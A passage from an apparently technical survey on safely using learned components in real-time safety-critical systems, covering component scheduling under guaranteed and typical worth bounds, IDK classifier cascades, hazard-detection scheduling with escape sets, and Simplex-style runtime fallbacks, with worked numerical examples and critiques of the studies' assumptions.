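| Formal verification | The tool is correct and the real arithmetic matches its model | The property holds for every input in the region |
| Failure-free testing | Independent trials that resemble operation, with every failure noticed | An upper limit on the average failure rate, at a stated confidence |
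| Calibration | New data resemble the held-out data | Confidence roughly matches average accuracy, without a guarantee |
| Split conformal prediction | Held-out and new cases are exchangeable | The set contains the right answer with a chosen average probability |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The right answer becomes known soon afterwards | The long-run share of misses is close to the target |

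Engineers can combine these methods. Suppose a camera component reports a range of distances that contains the true distance to an obstacle in 95% of images. Suppose also that engineers have formally proved that the braking controller acts correctly for every distance in any range it receives. Together, the camera component and controller then act correctly in at least 95% of images on average. Bensalem and colleagues propose a similar way to extend statistical guarantees from components to the whole system.

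The proof adds no errors in this example, but it cannot correct the camera's. At ten images a second, a miss rate of 5% means one wrong range every two seconds on average. Some of those misses will be harmless, but neither the proof nor the 95% figure shows which.

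## Choosing components when only bounds on their worth are known

A learned component that usually does well but can guarantee very little may still be useful in a safety-critical system, as long as another component can make up the shortfall when it does badly. Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a scheduling problem. In their 2020 model, a system works through a fixed series of stages. Each stage has several alternative components, some learned and some conventional, and the system picks one to run.

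Three numbers describe each component:

- *v* is its guaranteed worth, which it reaches or exceeds in every run.
- *v*ᵀ is its typical worth, which it reaches or exceeds in all but rare, pathological runs. This is a typical-case bound like those that Quinton and colleagues calculated for response times.
- *c* is its WCET. The model assumes that running times hardly vary, so *c* also serves as the actual duration.

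A run counts as correct, and therefore safe, if the worth from all its stages adds up to at least a target *V*. The system should choose the fastest safe way to do the work.

Agrawal and colleagues use a small example with two stages and a target of 10. The durations here are in milliseconds.

| Stage | Component | Guaranteed worth | Typical worth | WCET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 6 | 7 | 30 |
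| First | B | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Second | C | 7 | 8 | 50 |
| Second | D | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Second | E | 3 | 6 | 10 |

### Which choices are safe

Before the system chooses a component, it has to know how much worth the later stages can guarantee. Let Δᵢ be the most that stage *i* and all the stages after it can guarantee together. After the last stage this is zero, and each stage adds the largest guaranteed worth among its components:

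Δₙ = 0

Δᵢ = Δᵢ₊₁ + maxⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ

Here *n* is the number of stages, counted from 0, and *v*ᵢⱼ is the guaranteed worth of component *j* in stage *i*. In the example, Δ₂ is 0, Δ₁ is 7 and Δ₀ is 6 + 7 = 13. The system can guarantee its target only if Δ₀ ≥ *V*, and 13 is more than 10. (One sentence in the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

Suppose the system is about to start stage *i* and still needs worth *r*. Component *j* is safe to run if

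*v*ᵢⱼ + Δᵢ₊₁ ≥ *r*

The left side is the total worth still guaranteed if the system runs *j* now and then picks the component with the highest guarantee in every later stage. If that total is less than *r*, an unlucky run could miss the target whatever the system did afterwards. If it is at least *r*, the worth still missing after *j* has run is at most Δᵢ₊₁, so the next stage also has at least one safe component. A system that starts with a reachable target and only makes safe choices therefore has a safe component to run at every stage.

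Both A and B are safe in the first stage, because 6 + 7 and 4 + 7 are at least 10. In the second stage no later component can make up a shortfall, so the chosen component must guarantee everything that is still missing. If the system needs another 4, E is not safe, because it guarantees only 3, even though it typically delivers 6.

### Planning for the worst case or the typical case

Three of the six possible pairs guarantee a total worth of at least 10. A and C take 80 ms, A and D take 50 ms, and B and C take 60 ms. If the system cannot measure worth while it runs, the best plan is A followed by D.

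If the system can measure the worth of the first stage before it chooses the second component, B becomes an attractive first choice. B typically delivers at least 6, which leaves at most 4 to reach a total of 10. D can guarantee that, so the run takes 30 ms. If B delivers only 4 or 5, the system runs C instead of D, and the total still reaches 10, but the run takes 60 ms.

For longer series of stages, Agrawal and colleagues calculate the best choices in advance and store them in a table. Let *W*[*i*, *r*] be the shortest duration that the system can guarantee in every run when it starts stage *i* and still needs worth *r*. Let *T*[*i*, *r*] be the shortest duration that it can guarantee in every typical run. Then

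*W*[*i*, *r*] = min (*c*ᵢⱼ + *W*[*i* + 1, *r* − *v*ᵢⱼ])

*T*[*i*, *r*] = min (*c*ᵢⱼ + *T*[*i* + 1, *r* − *v*ᵀᵢⱼ])

where each minimum covers only the components that pass the safety check. After the last stage, both durations are zero if no worth is missing and infinite if some is. A negative *r* counts as zero.

The two formulas differ only in the worth assumed for the component that runs next. The safety check uses the guaranteed worth in both, so planning for the typical case changes how long a run takes but cannot make it miss the target.

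The calculation starts with the last stage, where the fastest safe component is E if the system needs 3 or less, D if it needs 4, and C if it needs 5 to 7. These results give the total duration for each choice in the first stage.

| First component | Planning for the worst case | Planning for the typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 + 20 = 50 ms | 30 + 10 = 40 ms |
| B | 10 + 50 = 60 ms | 10 + 20 = 30 ms |

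A planner that wants the best worst case starts with A, and one that wants the best typical case starts with B.

During operation, the system measures the worth obtained after each stage and looks up the next component. This also helps the worst-case plan when A delivers 7, because the system can then switch from D to E and finish in 40 ms. So with monitoring, starting with B typically saves 10 ms. If A always delivers 7, starting with B is faster on average as long as B falls short of its typical worth in less than a third of runs.

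The model keeps the duration short but sets no deadline. If the result were due within 55 ms, an engineer would have to reject the plan that starts with B, because B and C together take 60 ms. With that plan, the system would occasionally deliver enough worth only after the deadline.

Finding the best plan is NP-hard because it includes a version of the knapsack problem in which one item must be chosen from each of several groups. The tables are computed before the system runs, however, and computing them is still quick if worth is measured in coarse units. The number of steps is proportional to the product of the number of stages, the number of components per stage and the target, so ten stages with five components each and a target of 1,000 need about 50,000 steps.

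### How much time typical-case planning saves

Agrawal and colleagues compared the two kinds of planning on randomly generated tasks. Each stage had one conventional component, whose typical worth was no more than its guaranteed worth, and one learned component. The learned component had a lower guaranteed worth, but its typical worth was two to ten times that guarantee.

They also tried three simple rules that need no table. Each rule picks only from the safe components, so a poor rule wastes time without endangering the target. The durations below are relative to the best typical-case plan and averaged over 100 tasks per setting.

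| Method | Relative duration |
|---|---|
| Worst-case planning, with monitoring | 1.17 to 1.78 |
| Highest typical worth per unit of time | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Highest guaranteed worth | 2.24 to 6.15 |
| Shortest duration | 4.79 to 6.52 |

Worst-case planning therefore took 17% to 78% longer, while the rule based on worth per unit of time stayed within 14% of the optimum. For tasks with 100 stages, that rule took 8% longer than the optimum.

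Typical-case planning was bound to do better in this comparison, because every component in the simulation delivered exactly its typical worth. The experiment could only measure how much better, which depends on how far a learned component's typical worth exceeds its guarantee. Agrawal and colleagues had no measurements of this gap from real components. They call their evaluation "brief and somewhat cursory" and draw no general conclusions from it.

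The simulated runs also stopped as soon as they reached the target, even if some stages had not run. A car must run its path planner even when its obstacle detector does unusually well. Agrawal and colleagues say their broad conclusions stay the same if every stage has to run.

The best simple rule doesn't succeed on every workload. In *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components*, published earlier the same year, Agrawal and colleagues simulated 500 runs of each task, with ten stages per task and five components per stage. Worth and duration varied randomly between runs. In these simulations, choosing the safe component with the shortest typical duration came close to the optimum. Choosing by worth per unit of time did badly when slower components also delivered more, because the ratio was then almost the same for all of them. An engineer who wants a simple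 rule would have to test several on the actual workload.

### When uncertainties multiply

Adding up the components' worth is better suited to a series of steps that each contribute some progress than to a group of detectors that all answer the same question. Baruah and colleagues therefore adapted the model in 2022 for a vehicle that repeatedly checks whether its path is clear.

The vehicle has several components that can assess the path, using cameras, lidar, radar or other sources. It runs them one at a time. If one reports a hazard, the vehicle stops as quickly as it safely can. If one reports that the path is clear, it gives an uncertainty, which is its estimate of the probability that this answer is wrong. The vehicle multiplies these uncertainties together and keeps running components until the product is no higher than a limit *Q*. If the product is still above *Q* at a deadline *D*,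 an emergency handler takes over.

Running the components one at a time saves energy, because the vehicle can skip the remaining components once the results are certain enough. Some components, such as lidar and camera detectors, also do better when they can use another's result.

The example in the paper has three components, a deadline of 8 ms and a limit of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

| Component | Duration | Highest possible uncertainty | Highest typical uncertainty |
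|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 ms | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 3 ms | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 4 ms | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

Multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents, so worth is still additive in a sense. The components' guaranteed contributions are 3, 4 and 5, and the target is 9. But the deadline is now a condition of safety, and the system can choose the order of the components.

Running all three components would take 9 ms, which is too long. A plan fixed in advance has to use components 2 and 3, which guarantee a combined uncertainty of at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ in 7 ms. An adaptive plan runs component 3 first. If its uncertainty is 10⁻⁶ or lower, as it typically is, component 1 is enough to complete the check, for a total of 6 ms. Otherwise component 2 runs next, for a total of 7 ms. The adaptive plan is therefore never slower than the fixed one here, whereas starting with B in the earlier example lengthened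 the worst case from 50 to 60 ms.

Running component 1 before component 3 would also typically reach the limit in 6 ms, but that order isn't safe. If component 1 returns its worst uncertainty, 10⁻³, the other two have to supply 10⁻⁶ in the remaining 6 ms. Running both takes 7 ms, and the better one alone guarantees only 10⁻⁵. If component 3 runs first and does badly, the limit can still be met.

To find such plans, Baruah and colleagues calculate *M*(*S*, *d*), the lowest uncertainty that a set of components *S* can guarantee within time *d*. If the system still has to reduce its uncertainty by a factor *q* in that time, component *i* is safe to run next when

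*M*(*S* without *i*, *d* − *d*ᵢ) ≤ *q*/*q*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the component's duration and *q*ᵢ its highest possible uncertainty. This does the same job as the safety check in the 2020 model, but it needs an entry for every possible set of remaining components. Three components have seven non-empty subsets, while 20 have more than a million.

A second calculation finds the order that is fastest in typical runs. The result is one main sequence, plus a replacement sequence to use if a component exceeds its typical uncertainty. After switching to a replacement, the system doesn't go back, even if the next component does unusually well. This loses some speed but makes each decision during operation trivial. Preparing the plans took about 15 minutes for 20 components and less than a second for ten, and Baruah and colleagues expect real systems to use ten at most.

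The gain over a fixed plan can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the deadline is 100 ms and the limit is 10⁻⁶. One component takes 99 ms and guarantees 10⁻⁴. Two others take 1 ms each, typically reach 10⁻⁴ and guarantee only 10⁻². A fixed plan must include the slow component and one fast one, which takes 100 ms. An adaptive plan runs a fast component first. If the result is typical, it runs the other fast component and finishes after 2 ms. If the result is poor, 99 ms remain for the slow component.

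In simulations with 3 to 20 components, the adaptive plan usually took less than half as long as the best fixed plan under typical conditions. Baruah and colleagues also looked for cases in which the adaptive plan would be slower. Apart from some contrived cases that seemed extremely rare, it was at least as fast as long as components returned their worst uncertainty less than 45% of the time. The components were randomly generated, and the researchers had found no convincing evidence of how real ones are distributed.

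### What happens if a guarantee is wrong

If B hardly ever delivers its typical figure of 6, the system will often need C and take 60 ms, but it will still reach a total of 10. An error in a typical figure therefore makes the system slower, whereas an error in a guaranteed figure can make it unsafe. If D is supposed to guarantee 4 but delivers 3 after B has delivered 6, the total is 9, and there is no later stage to correct it.

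An error in an earlier stage does less harm if the system detects it. If B delivered 3 instead of 4, C would still bring the total to 10. If B delivered 2, the system would detect that it could no longer guarantee its target and could at least call an emergency handler.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that engineers could set the typical worth to the lowest value observed in extensive measurements and derive the guaranteed worth from a proof under pessimistic assumptions. Taking measurements is practical, and an error in the typical worth would not endanger anyone. The researchers admit that proving a guaranteed worth is a major "ask", and neither the proofs nor the statistical methods described earlier provide one for a perception network.

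Engineers could accept guarantees that hold in nearly every run, but this would weaken the safety claim. Suppose the guarantees of A and D each fail in at most one run in 1,000. The fixed plan that uses both could then miss its target in up to two runs in 1,000. At ten runs a second, that is up to 72 misses an hour.

Another weakness of adaptive plans is that the system must know how much worth it has already obtained. If B delivers 4 but the monitor measures 6, the system will choose D and end up with 8. The run is then unsafe even though all the guarantees in the table hold. The fixed plan of A and D always takes 50 ms, but it doesn't depend on such a measurement. A car cannot measure an obstacle detector's worth exactly while driving. A monitor that reliably underestimates the worth would be safe, but the adaptive plan would then save less time.

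In the 2022 model, each component reports its own uncertainty, and Baruah and colleagues accept these reports as accurate. That makes the bound in the table a strange guarantee. A camera component whose uncertainty never exceeds 10⁻³ would report at least 99.9% confidence even in thick fog, so either it works reliably in fog or its reported confidence is too high. A component that reported its uncertainty accurately would sometimes report almost complete uncertainty, so its highest possible uncertainty would be close to 1.

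Multiplying the uncertainties also assumes that the components err independently. If they did, engineers could support 10⁻⁹ with 330,000 trials instead of the three billion needed to show it directly. By the earlier rule for failure-free tests, 330,000 trials are enough to support 10⁻⁴ for component 2 and 10⁻⁵ for component 3. Butler and Finelli rejected this shortcut because engineers cannot demonstrate such independence.

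Fixed bounds for each component may also be too crude. In *Toward state-aware scheduling of machine-learning workloads*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) point out that a learned model's performance depends on the state of the system or its surroundings, which other models' results can help reveal. If a detector can guarantee a worth of 6 by day and nothing at night, a single guarantee covering both must be zero. Engineers could prepare one table for day and another for night, but using the wrong one would undermine the guarantee. Yuhas and Easwaran add that switching models may affect whether other tasks on the same computer meet their deadlines.

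Agrawal and colleagues had already considered a similar case, in which one stage counts the people in an image and how well the next stage's classifiers work depends on that count. They argue that their framework still applies because the worst-case figures stay the same, although planning for the typical case gets harder.

### Using a component that guarantees nothing

A learned component has to guarantee only the part of the target worth that the other components cannot deliver, and that part can be zero. If the target in the first example were 7 instead of 10, the system could start with a component that guarantees nothing, since C alone can deliver 7. With the original target of 10, the first component has to guarantee at least 3. Baruah and colleagues expect adaptive plans to gain most from components that are typically very good but nearly useless in the worst case, because a fixed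 plan would never include them.

Two of the three researchers behind the 2020 model later helped to develop an approach that doesn't need a bound on the learned component's worth. In *The Safe and Effective Use of Low-Assurance Predictions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues (2023) hold that most widely used learned components cannot give guarantees with enough assurance for safety-critical work. They therefore treat such a component's output as a prediction that may be completely wrong, and they limit the loss a wrong prediction can cause.

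The first example is about saving energy. A program has to finish by a deadline. The processor can run at any speed, but running faster takes more energy for the same work. Suppose the program needs at most 100 units of work, the deadline is 100 ms, and the energy per unit of work is proportional to the speed. Without a prediction, the processor should run at 1 unit per ms, which is just enough for the worst case.

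Now suppose a learned component predicts that this run will need only 40 units. Slowing the processor to 0.4 units per ms would miss the deadline whenever the prediction was too low, so the processor runs just fast enough to finish the predicted work by an earlier, virtual deadline. If the program hasn't finished by then, the processor speeds up enough to complete the worst case on time. The latest possible virtual deadline depends on how much extra energy the designers will accept when the prediction is wrong. If they accept 25%, it is 64 ms.

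| Work actually needed | Speed | Energy with prediction | Energy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 0.625 throughout | 25 | 40 |
| 100 units | 0.625 for 64 ms, then 1.67 | 125 | 100 |

A correct prediction saves 37.5% of the energy, and a wrong one increases energy use by at most 25%. The program meets its deadline in both cases, provided the WCET is right and the processor can reach the higher speed.

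This seems a sounder basis for safety than a guaranteed worth that nobody knows how to establish, but it works here because the WCET is a trusted bound that does not depend on the learned component. There is no such bound on whether a classifier's answer is right, so Agrawal and colleagues rely on a backup that engineers trust, which may be a slower conventional classifier or a person.

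## Combining classifiers before a deadline

A person or a slow conventional classifier may be a trustworthy backup, but often takes too long to check every image. The system can save the backup for hard images if its faster classifiers return "I don't know" instead of guessing. Engineers make these classifiers, called IDK classifiers, from ordinary ones by choosing a confidence threshold. An IDK classifier returns a class if its confidence reaches the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise.

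An IDK cascade runs classifiers one after another, starting with a fast one, until one returns a class instead of "I don't know". It is similar to a network with early exits, except that the classifiers are separate, so engineers can combine existing networks without retraining them.

*IDK Cascades* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2017) proposed this arrangement after comparing six image classifiers. The fastest processed more than ten times as many images per second as the slowest, yet about 48% of the test images were easy enough for all six to classify correctly. The best cascade ran ResNet-50 first and the deeper ResNet-152 second. It was as accurate as ResNet-152 alone but needed 37% less computation. Adding a third, faster network in front increased the computation because too many images then went through all three.

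### Average time and longest time

Baruah, Burns and Wu (2021), in *Optimal Synthesis of IDK-Cascades*, give an example with a final classifier that takes 10 ms and always returns a class (the times here are in milliseconds). A faster classifier takes 5 ms and returns a class for 60% of inputs. If it runs first, the final classifier is needed for only 40% of inputs, so the average time is

5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 ms

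This saves 1 ms on average, but the longest run now takes 15 ms instead of 10.

In general, let *d*₁ be the faster classifier's duration, *p*₁ its chance of returning a class and *d*₀ the duration of the final classifier. Running the faster one first saves time on average if *d*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*d*₀ is less than *d*₀, which means

*d*₁ < *p*₁*d*₀

Here 5 is less than 0.6 × 10. A classifier that took 3 ms but succeeded on only 20% of inputs would not be worth running, because 3 is more than 0.2 × 10.

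The order of the classifiers also affects how long a cascade takes on average. Suppose classifiers *i* and *j* are next to each other in the cascade. Running *i* first takes *dᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*)*dⱼ* on average, and running *j* first takes *dⱼ* + (1 − *pⱼ*)*dᵢ*. Running *i* first is therefore faster when *dᵢ*/*pᵢ* is less than *dⱼ*/*pⱼ*. If the classifiers succeed independently of each other, the average time is shortest when they run in increasing order of duration divided by success rate.

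| Classifier | Duration (ms) | Returns a class | Duration ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 8.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 20% | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 75% | 8 |
| Final | 10 | 100% | 10 |

Classifier 3 should run first, then classifier 1, then the final classifier. The average time is 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.4 × 10 = 8.25 ms. Classifier 2 comes after the final classifier, so it never runs.

This cascade takes 21 ms if all three classifiers have to run. That rarely happens, but the deadline has to allow for it, so a deadline under 21 ms rules the cascade out.

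| Deadline (ms) | Best cascade | Average (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or more | 3, 1, final | 8.25 | 21 |
| 16 to under 21 | 3, final | 8.5 | 16 |
| 15 to under 16 | 1, final | 9 | 15 |
| 10 to under 15 | Final only | 10 | 10 |

To find the best cascade for a deadline, Baruah and colleagues sort the classifiers by the same ratio and work backwards from the final one. Let *E*(*t*, *k*) be the lowest average time when *t* remains and only classifier *k* and those after it are available. Then

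*E*(*t*, *k*) = min { *E*(*t*, *k* + 1), *dₖ* + (1 − *pₖ*) · *E*(*t* − *dₖ*, *k* + 1) }

The first term is for skipping classifier *k* and the second is for running it. If the final classifier no longer fits, *E* is infinite, so the calculation never selects a cascade that could miss the deadline. This guarantee depends on the durations being true upper bounds. A wrong success rate makes the cascade slower than expected but doesn't make it miss the deadline.

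### What counts as success

A cascade succeeds when it returns a class, even if the class is wrong. Baruah and colleagues assume that answers above the threshold are correct and leave it to machine-learning researchers to ensure this.

In *Scheduling IDK classifiers with arbitrary dependences to minimize the expected time*, Abdelzaher, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) choose each threshold by running the classifier on labelled data, sorting its answers by confidence and taking the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the answers above it are right. For four versions of ResNet with 18 to 152 layers, the thresholds were between 0.89 and 0.91. Up to one in 20 of the answers that count as successful may therefore be wrong.

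If no final classifier can handle every input, engineers can instead require the cascade to return a class for, say, 95% of inputs. Abdelzaher and colleagues calculate that at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of all inputs then get the right class.

This calculation can be too optimistic, because a later classifier runs only on inputs that the earlier ones could not classify. Suppose the first classifier returns a class for 900 of 1,000 images and gets 855 right. The second would return a class for all 1,000, getting 890 of those 900 right and 60 of the 100 harder ones. Each classifier is right on 95% of the images it classifies. In the cascade, however, the second classifier runs only on the 100 harder images, so 915 of the 1,000 answers are right. Engineers can avoid this error by measuring the accuracy of the whole cascade on held-out data.

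Wang and colleagues also tested a cascade in which a person was the final classifier. A network used driving videos to predict whether the car would go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. On its own, it was correct 84.5% of the time.

| Accuracy of network and person together | Inputs passed to the person |
|---|---|
| 95.1% | 28.9% |
| 99.1% | 59.7% |
| 99.9% | 80.7% |

The network was wrong about 15.5% of the inputs, but the person had to classify 80.7% of them to remove nearly all the errors. The network's uncertainty was therefore a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The researchers assumed that the person was always right. In a moving car, the person would also have to answer before the deadline.

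### Classifiers that fail on the same inputs

The average of 8.25 ms assumes that classifier 1 succeeds on 60% of the inputs that classifier 3 could not classify. In practice it would probably succeed on fewer, because a dark or blurred image is hard for both.

Abdelzaher and colleagues measured this effect for the four versions of ResNet on 50,000 images. Run separately, the networks returned "I don't know" for 57%, 51%, 46% and 41% of the images. If these failures were independent, all four networks would fail on 5.4% of the images, but they failed together on 31.8%.

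The difference matters because those images go to a slow final classifier, assumed to take 1,000 ms. Under independence, the predicted average for the cascade was 111 ms, while the measured failures gave 405 ms. The serious error was in the predicted time, since the order of networks chosen under independence was only 0.05 ms slower on average than the best one.

Using different kinds of sensor helped but did not make the classifiers independent. In a second experiment, which used sound, ground vibration and camera images, all four classifiers failed on the same 3.1% of samples, compared with the 1.3% expected if they were independent.

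Abdelzaher and colleagues record which classifiers succeed on each sample, so they don't have to assume that classifiers succeed or fail independently. With *n* classifiers, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of success and failure. The chance that the next classifier is needed is the share of samples on which all the earlier ones failed. This share doesn't depend on the order in which the earlier ones ran, so a program can find the best cascade without trying every order.

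They checked the ResNet figures on 10,000 images from another collection. Average times were 2% to 3% shorter than predicted, and the share of images that received a class was about three percentage points lower. The differences are small, but the researchers did not report how often the answers were right on the new images.

### Limiting the effect of wrong estimates

The measured success rates may still be wrong on the road, so Baruah, Burns and Davis (2023) treat them as predictions in *Optimal Synthesis of Robust IDK Classifier Cascades*. Engineers set a limit on the ratio of the cascade's average running time to that of the best possible cascade, and the limit must hold whatever the true success rates are. The method rules out every cascade that could exceed the limit or miss the deadline, then uses the predictions to choose among the rest.

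In their example, two IDK classifiers take 5 ms and 8 ms, and the final classifier takes 20 ms. A system that runs only the final classifier always needs 20 ms. If the 5 ms classifier would have succeeded on nearly every input, the best cascade would average about 5 ms, so the system could be four times slower than necessary. A cascade of all three classifiers limits this factor to 1.65, which it reaches when neither fast classifier ever succeeds and every input takes 33 ms instead of 20 ms.

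| Deadline (ms) | Cascade with the lowest limit | Times longer than the best cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 33 or more | 5 ms, 8 ms, final | At most 1.65 |
| 25 to under 33 | 5 ms, final | At most 3.125 |
| 20 to under 25 | Final only | At most 4 |

A tighter deadline therefore leaves less protection against wrong predictions. The method also limits only the time lost. If a classifier returns a wrong class with high confidence, the cascade still stops and uses that class.

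### Checking for hazards

Stopping at the first confident answer is risky when a vehicle is checking whether its path is clear, because one wrong "clear" would end the check. Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues (2023) use a more cautious rule in *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty*. The system reports a hazard if any classifier returns "hazard", and it reports "clear" only if every classifier it has run returns "clear".

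With this rule, an extra classifier can catch more hazards, but it takes time and can cause more false alarms. Engineers set a maximum share of missed hazards and a deadline, and the method then minimizes false alarms within those limits.

The researchers' 2022 model multiplied the components' own uncertainty estimates. The new method instead counts the components' mistakes on labelled data. It also allows running times to vary.

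The data came from a project to detect enemy vehicles on a battlefield. Three kinds of vehicle drove past microphones and a ground-vibration sensor at a US Army research site for 115 minutes in total. The system had to recognise one kind, the hazard, and ignore the other two. Abdelzaher and colleagues identify the hazard in their slides as the Warthog, an unmanned ground vehicle. The researchers used 1,800 one-second recordings, 600 of them with the hazard. They ran the classifiers on one core of a Raspberry Pi 4. The maximum time in the table is the time within which 99% of runs finished.

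| Classifier | Input | Missed hazards | False alarms | Maximum time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound and vibration | 11.83% | 0.75% | 25.1 |
| B | Sound and vibration, different training | 13.83% | 0.42% | 23.9 |
| C | Sound | 36.00% | 2.00% | 17.6 |
| D | Vibration | 20.83% | 3.58% | 16.2 |
| E | Sound and vibration, simpler network | 18.50% | 2.50% | 5.3 |

Suppose the system may miss at most 8.5% of hazards and has a deadline of 50 ms. No single classifier has a low enough miss rate, so the system has to combine several.

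Multiplying the miss rates of A, B and E, which assumes that their misses are independent, gives a combined miss rate of about 0.3%, or two of the 600 hazards. In the recordings, all three missed the same 48 hazards, or 8%, which is about 26 times the predicted rate. All five classifiers missed the same 36 hazards, so combining them could not bring the miss rate below 6%, even with unlimited time.

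### Latest start times and escape sets

A fixed choice of classifiers has to fit into 50 ms even if each one takes its maximum time. Of the combinations that fit and miss at most 8.5% of hazards, A, C and E together have the lowest false-alarm rate, at 4.58%. A, B and E together would have a rate of only 3.08%, but they could take 54.3 ms.

Most runs are faster than that. If each classifier finishes within its 70th-percentile time, A, B and E finish within 40.1 ms. Abdelzaher and colleagues therefore make A, B, E the preferred order. To prepare for slow runs, they calculate in advance an escape set for each point in the order, which is the group of classifiers that can bring the miss rate below the limit in the shortest guaranteed time. They also calculate the latest time at which each preferred classifier may start. If a classifier can't start by then, the system runs the escape set instead.

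The latest time the preferred classifier can start is the deadline minus its own maximum run time and that of the escape set that might have to follow it. Once A and B have run, only E is still needed, so B has to start by 50 − 23.85 − 5.3 = 20.85 ms.

| Preferred classifier | Latest start (ms) | Escape set if it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | C and D |
| B | 20.85 | D and E |
| E | 44.7 | E |

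A starts at once and typically finishes by 18.2 ms, which leaves time for B. If B starts at the last permitted moment and takes its maximum time, it finishes at 44.7 ms, and E finishes at 50 ms. If A takes 25.1 ms, it is too late to start B, so the system runs D and E and finishes by 46.6 ms. Together, A, D and E miss 7% of hazards, which is also within the limit.

To find the preferred order, the method examines every combination of classifiers. It adds a classifier only if, after the earlier classifiers have taken their typical times, enough time remains for the new classifier and its escape set to take their maximum times. The method rejects the combination of A, B and C because A and B typically take 36.0 ms and C may then need another 17.6 ms. This combination would cause even fewer false alarms (2.75%) and would typically finish in 48.2 ms.

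When A is slow, the plan has more false alarms than the fixed choice, because A, D and E together have a false-alarm rate of 6.17%, compared with 4.58% for the fixed choice. A misses the 20.85 ms limit in fewer than 30% of runs, so if its slow runs are unrelated to the recording, the plan's average false-alarm rate is at most about 4.0%, which is still lower than the fixed choice's.

Choosing the escape set with the fewest false alarms among those that finish in time seems better than always choosing the fastest, and would remove this disadvantage in the example. The method chooses D and E because they are the fastest escape set, but C and E would still finish by 48.0 ms after a slow A. The system would then have run A, C and E, the same combination as the fixed choice, with 4.58% false alarms instead of 6.17%.

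### The comparison over 1,000 runs

Abdelzaher and colleagues then simulated 1,000 runs with seven classifiers. In each run they chose a random deadline between 33 and 67 ms and a random limit on missed hazards between 6.67% and 8.33%. They kept only limits that a fixed choice could meet, and took the running times from their recordings.

| Method | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed choice | 6.2% |
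| Preferred order with escape sets | 5.2% |
| Perfect foresight of running times | 4.8% |

The last method is hypothetical because it requires knowing how long each classifier will take before running it. The adaptive method achieved about 70% of the improvement that this knowledge would bring. The average was the same whether the researchers took typical times from the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile. The fixed choice did better than the adaptive method in 3% to 9% of runs, depending on the percentile.

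They also considered requiring two of the seven classifiers to agree before the system reports a hazard. This would miss 8.17% of hazards and give 3.42% false alarms. Using only classifiers A, B and E with the original rule does slightly better on both counts, although other voting rules might do better still.

### How reliable the two limits are

The method guarantees both limits only if the maximum times and miss rates are right. Each classifier exceeds its stated maximum time in about 1% of runs, so at least one of three may do so in up to 3% of runs. Many of these runs would still meet the deadline because another classifier was fast. Abdelzaher and colleagues say engineers who need more reliable figures could use static or measurement-based timing analysis.

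They also suggest stopping any classifier that exceeds its maximum time and treating its answer as "hazard". This is safe if responding to a false alarm is safe, but it could raise the system's false alarm rate, otherwise 3.08%, by up to three percentage points.

The running times of different classifiers were almost uncorrelated in the recordings, but another program or a hot processor could slow all of them at once. If the classifiers still finished within their maximum times, this would only make the system use its escape sets more often. Otherwise, the system could miss the deadline.

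The miss rates are also estimates. Even if the 600 hazard recordings were independent, 48 misses would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 10%, and the limit is 8.5%. The researchers also used the same recordings to choose the best combination and to estimate its error rates, so part of its advantage may be luck.

In their study of IDK cascades, Abdelzaher and colleagues recommend at least 100 samples for each combination of classifier successes and failures. By that rule, five classifiers need 3,200 samples and seven need 12,800, but only 1,800 are available. Because error rates may differ between environments, the hazard study suggests preparing separate figures for each one.

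Both studies treat each input separately, so an 8% miss rate doesn't show how often the system would miss the same vehicle for several seconds in a row.

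## Monitors and fallbacks for late or wrong results

Escape sets help a system finish its checks on time, but every classifier it runs may still miss the same hazard. Another part of the system then has to prevent the mistake from causing harm. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, originally to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

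A Simplex system has two controllers and a decision module that switches between them. The capable controller, which may be a neural network, runs in normal operation and needs no verification. The fallback controller is simple enough to verify. The decision module monitors the system and determines which controller's commands reach the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the capable controller. For example, a delivery robot's fallback only has to keep the robot from hitting people. Stankovic and Ramamritham's error handler takes over when a result is late, whereas a Simplex fallback can also take over when a result is wrong.

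### One control cycle

The switch relies on the recoverable set, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A state consists of the quantities that determine how the machine will move next, such as its position, direction and speed.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a complete control cycle for a robot that follows a path. While the learned controller is in charge, each cycle has four steps:

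1. The learned controller reads the current state and proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this command would lead to.
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the robot carries out the command.
4. If it is not, the fallback takes over and issues its own command.

The robot starts in a recoverable state and carries out a command only if the next state is predicted to be recoverable too. If the predictions are right, the fallback can therefore recover the robot whenever the module rejects a command.

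After taking over, the fallback steers the robot back until it is well inside the recoverable set. If the module returned control to the learned controller at the edge, the robot might cross it again at once, and the two controllers would alternate rapidly, which can wear out the motors and make the motion jerky.

### Finding the recoverable set

For a simple machine, engineers can approximate the recoverable set with a formula. Suppose a controller balances a pole that leans by *θ* degrees and is falling at *ω* degrees per second, and the fallback can recover whenever

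(*θ*/10)² + (*ω*/50)² < 1

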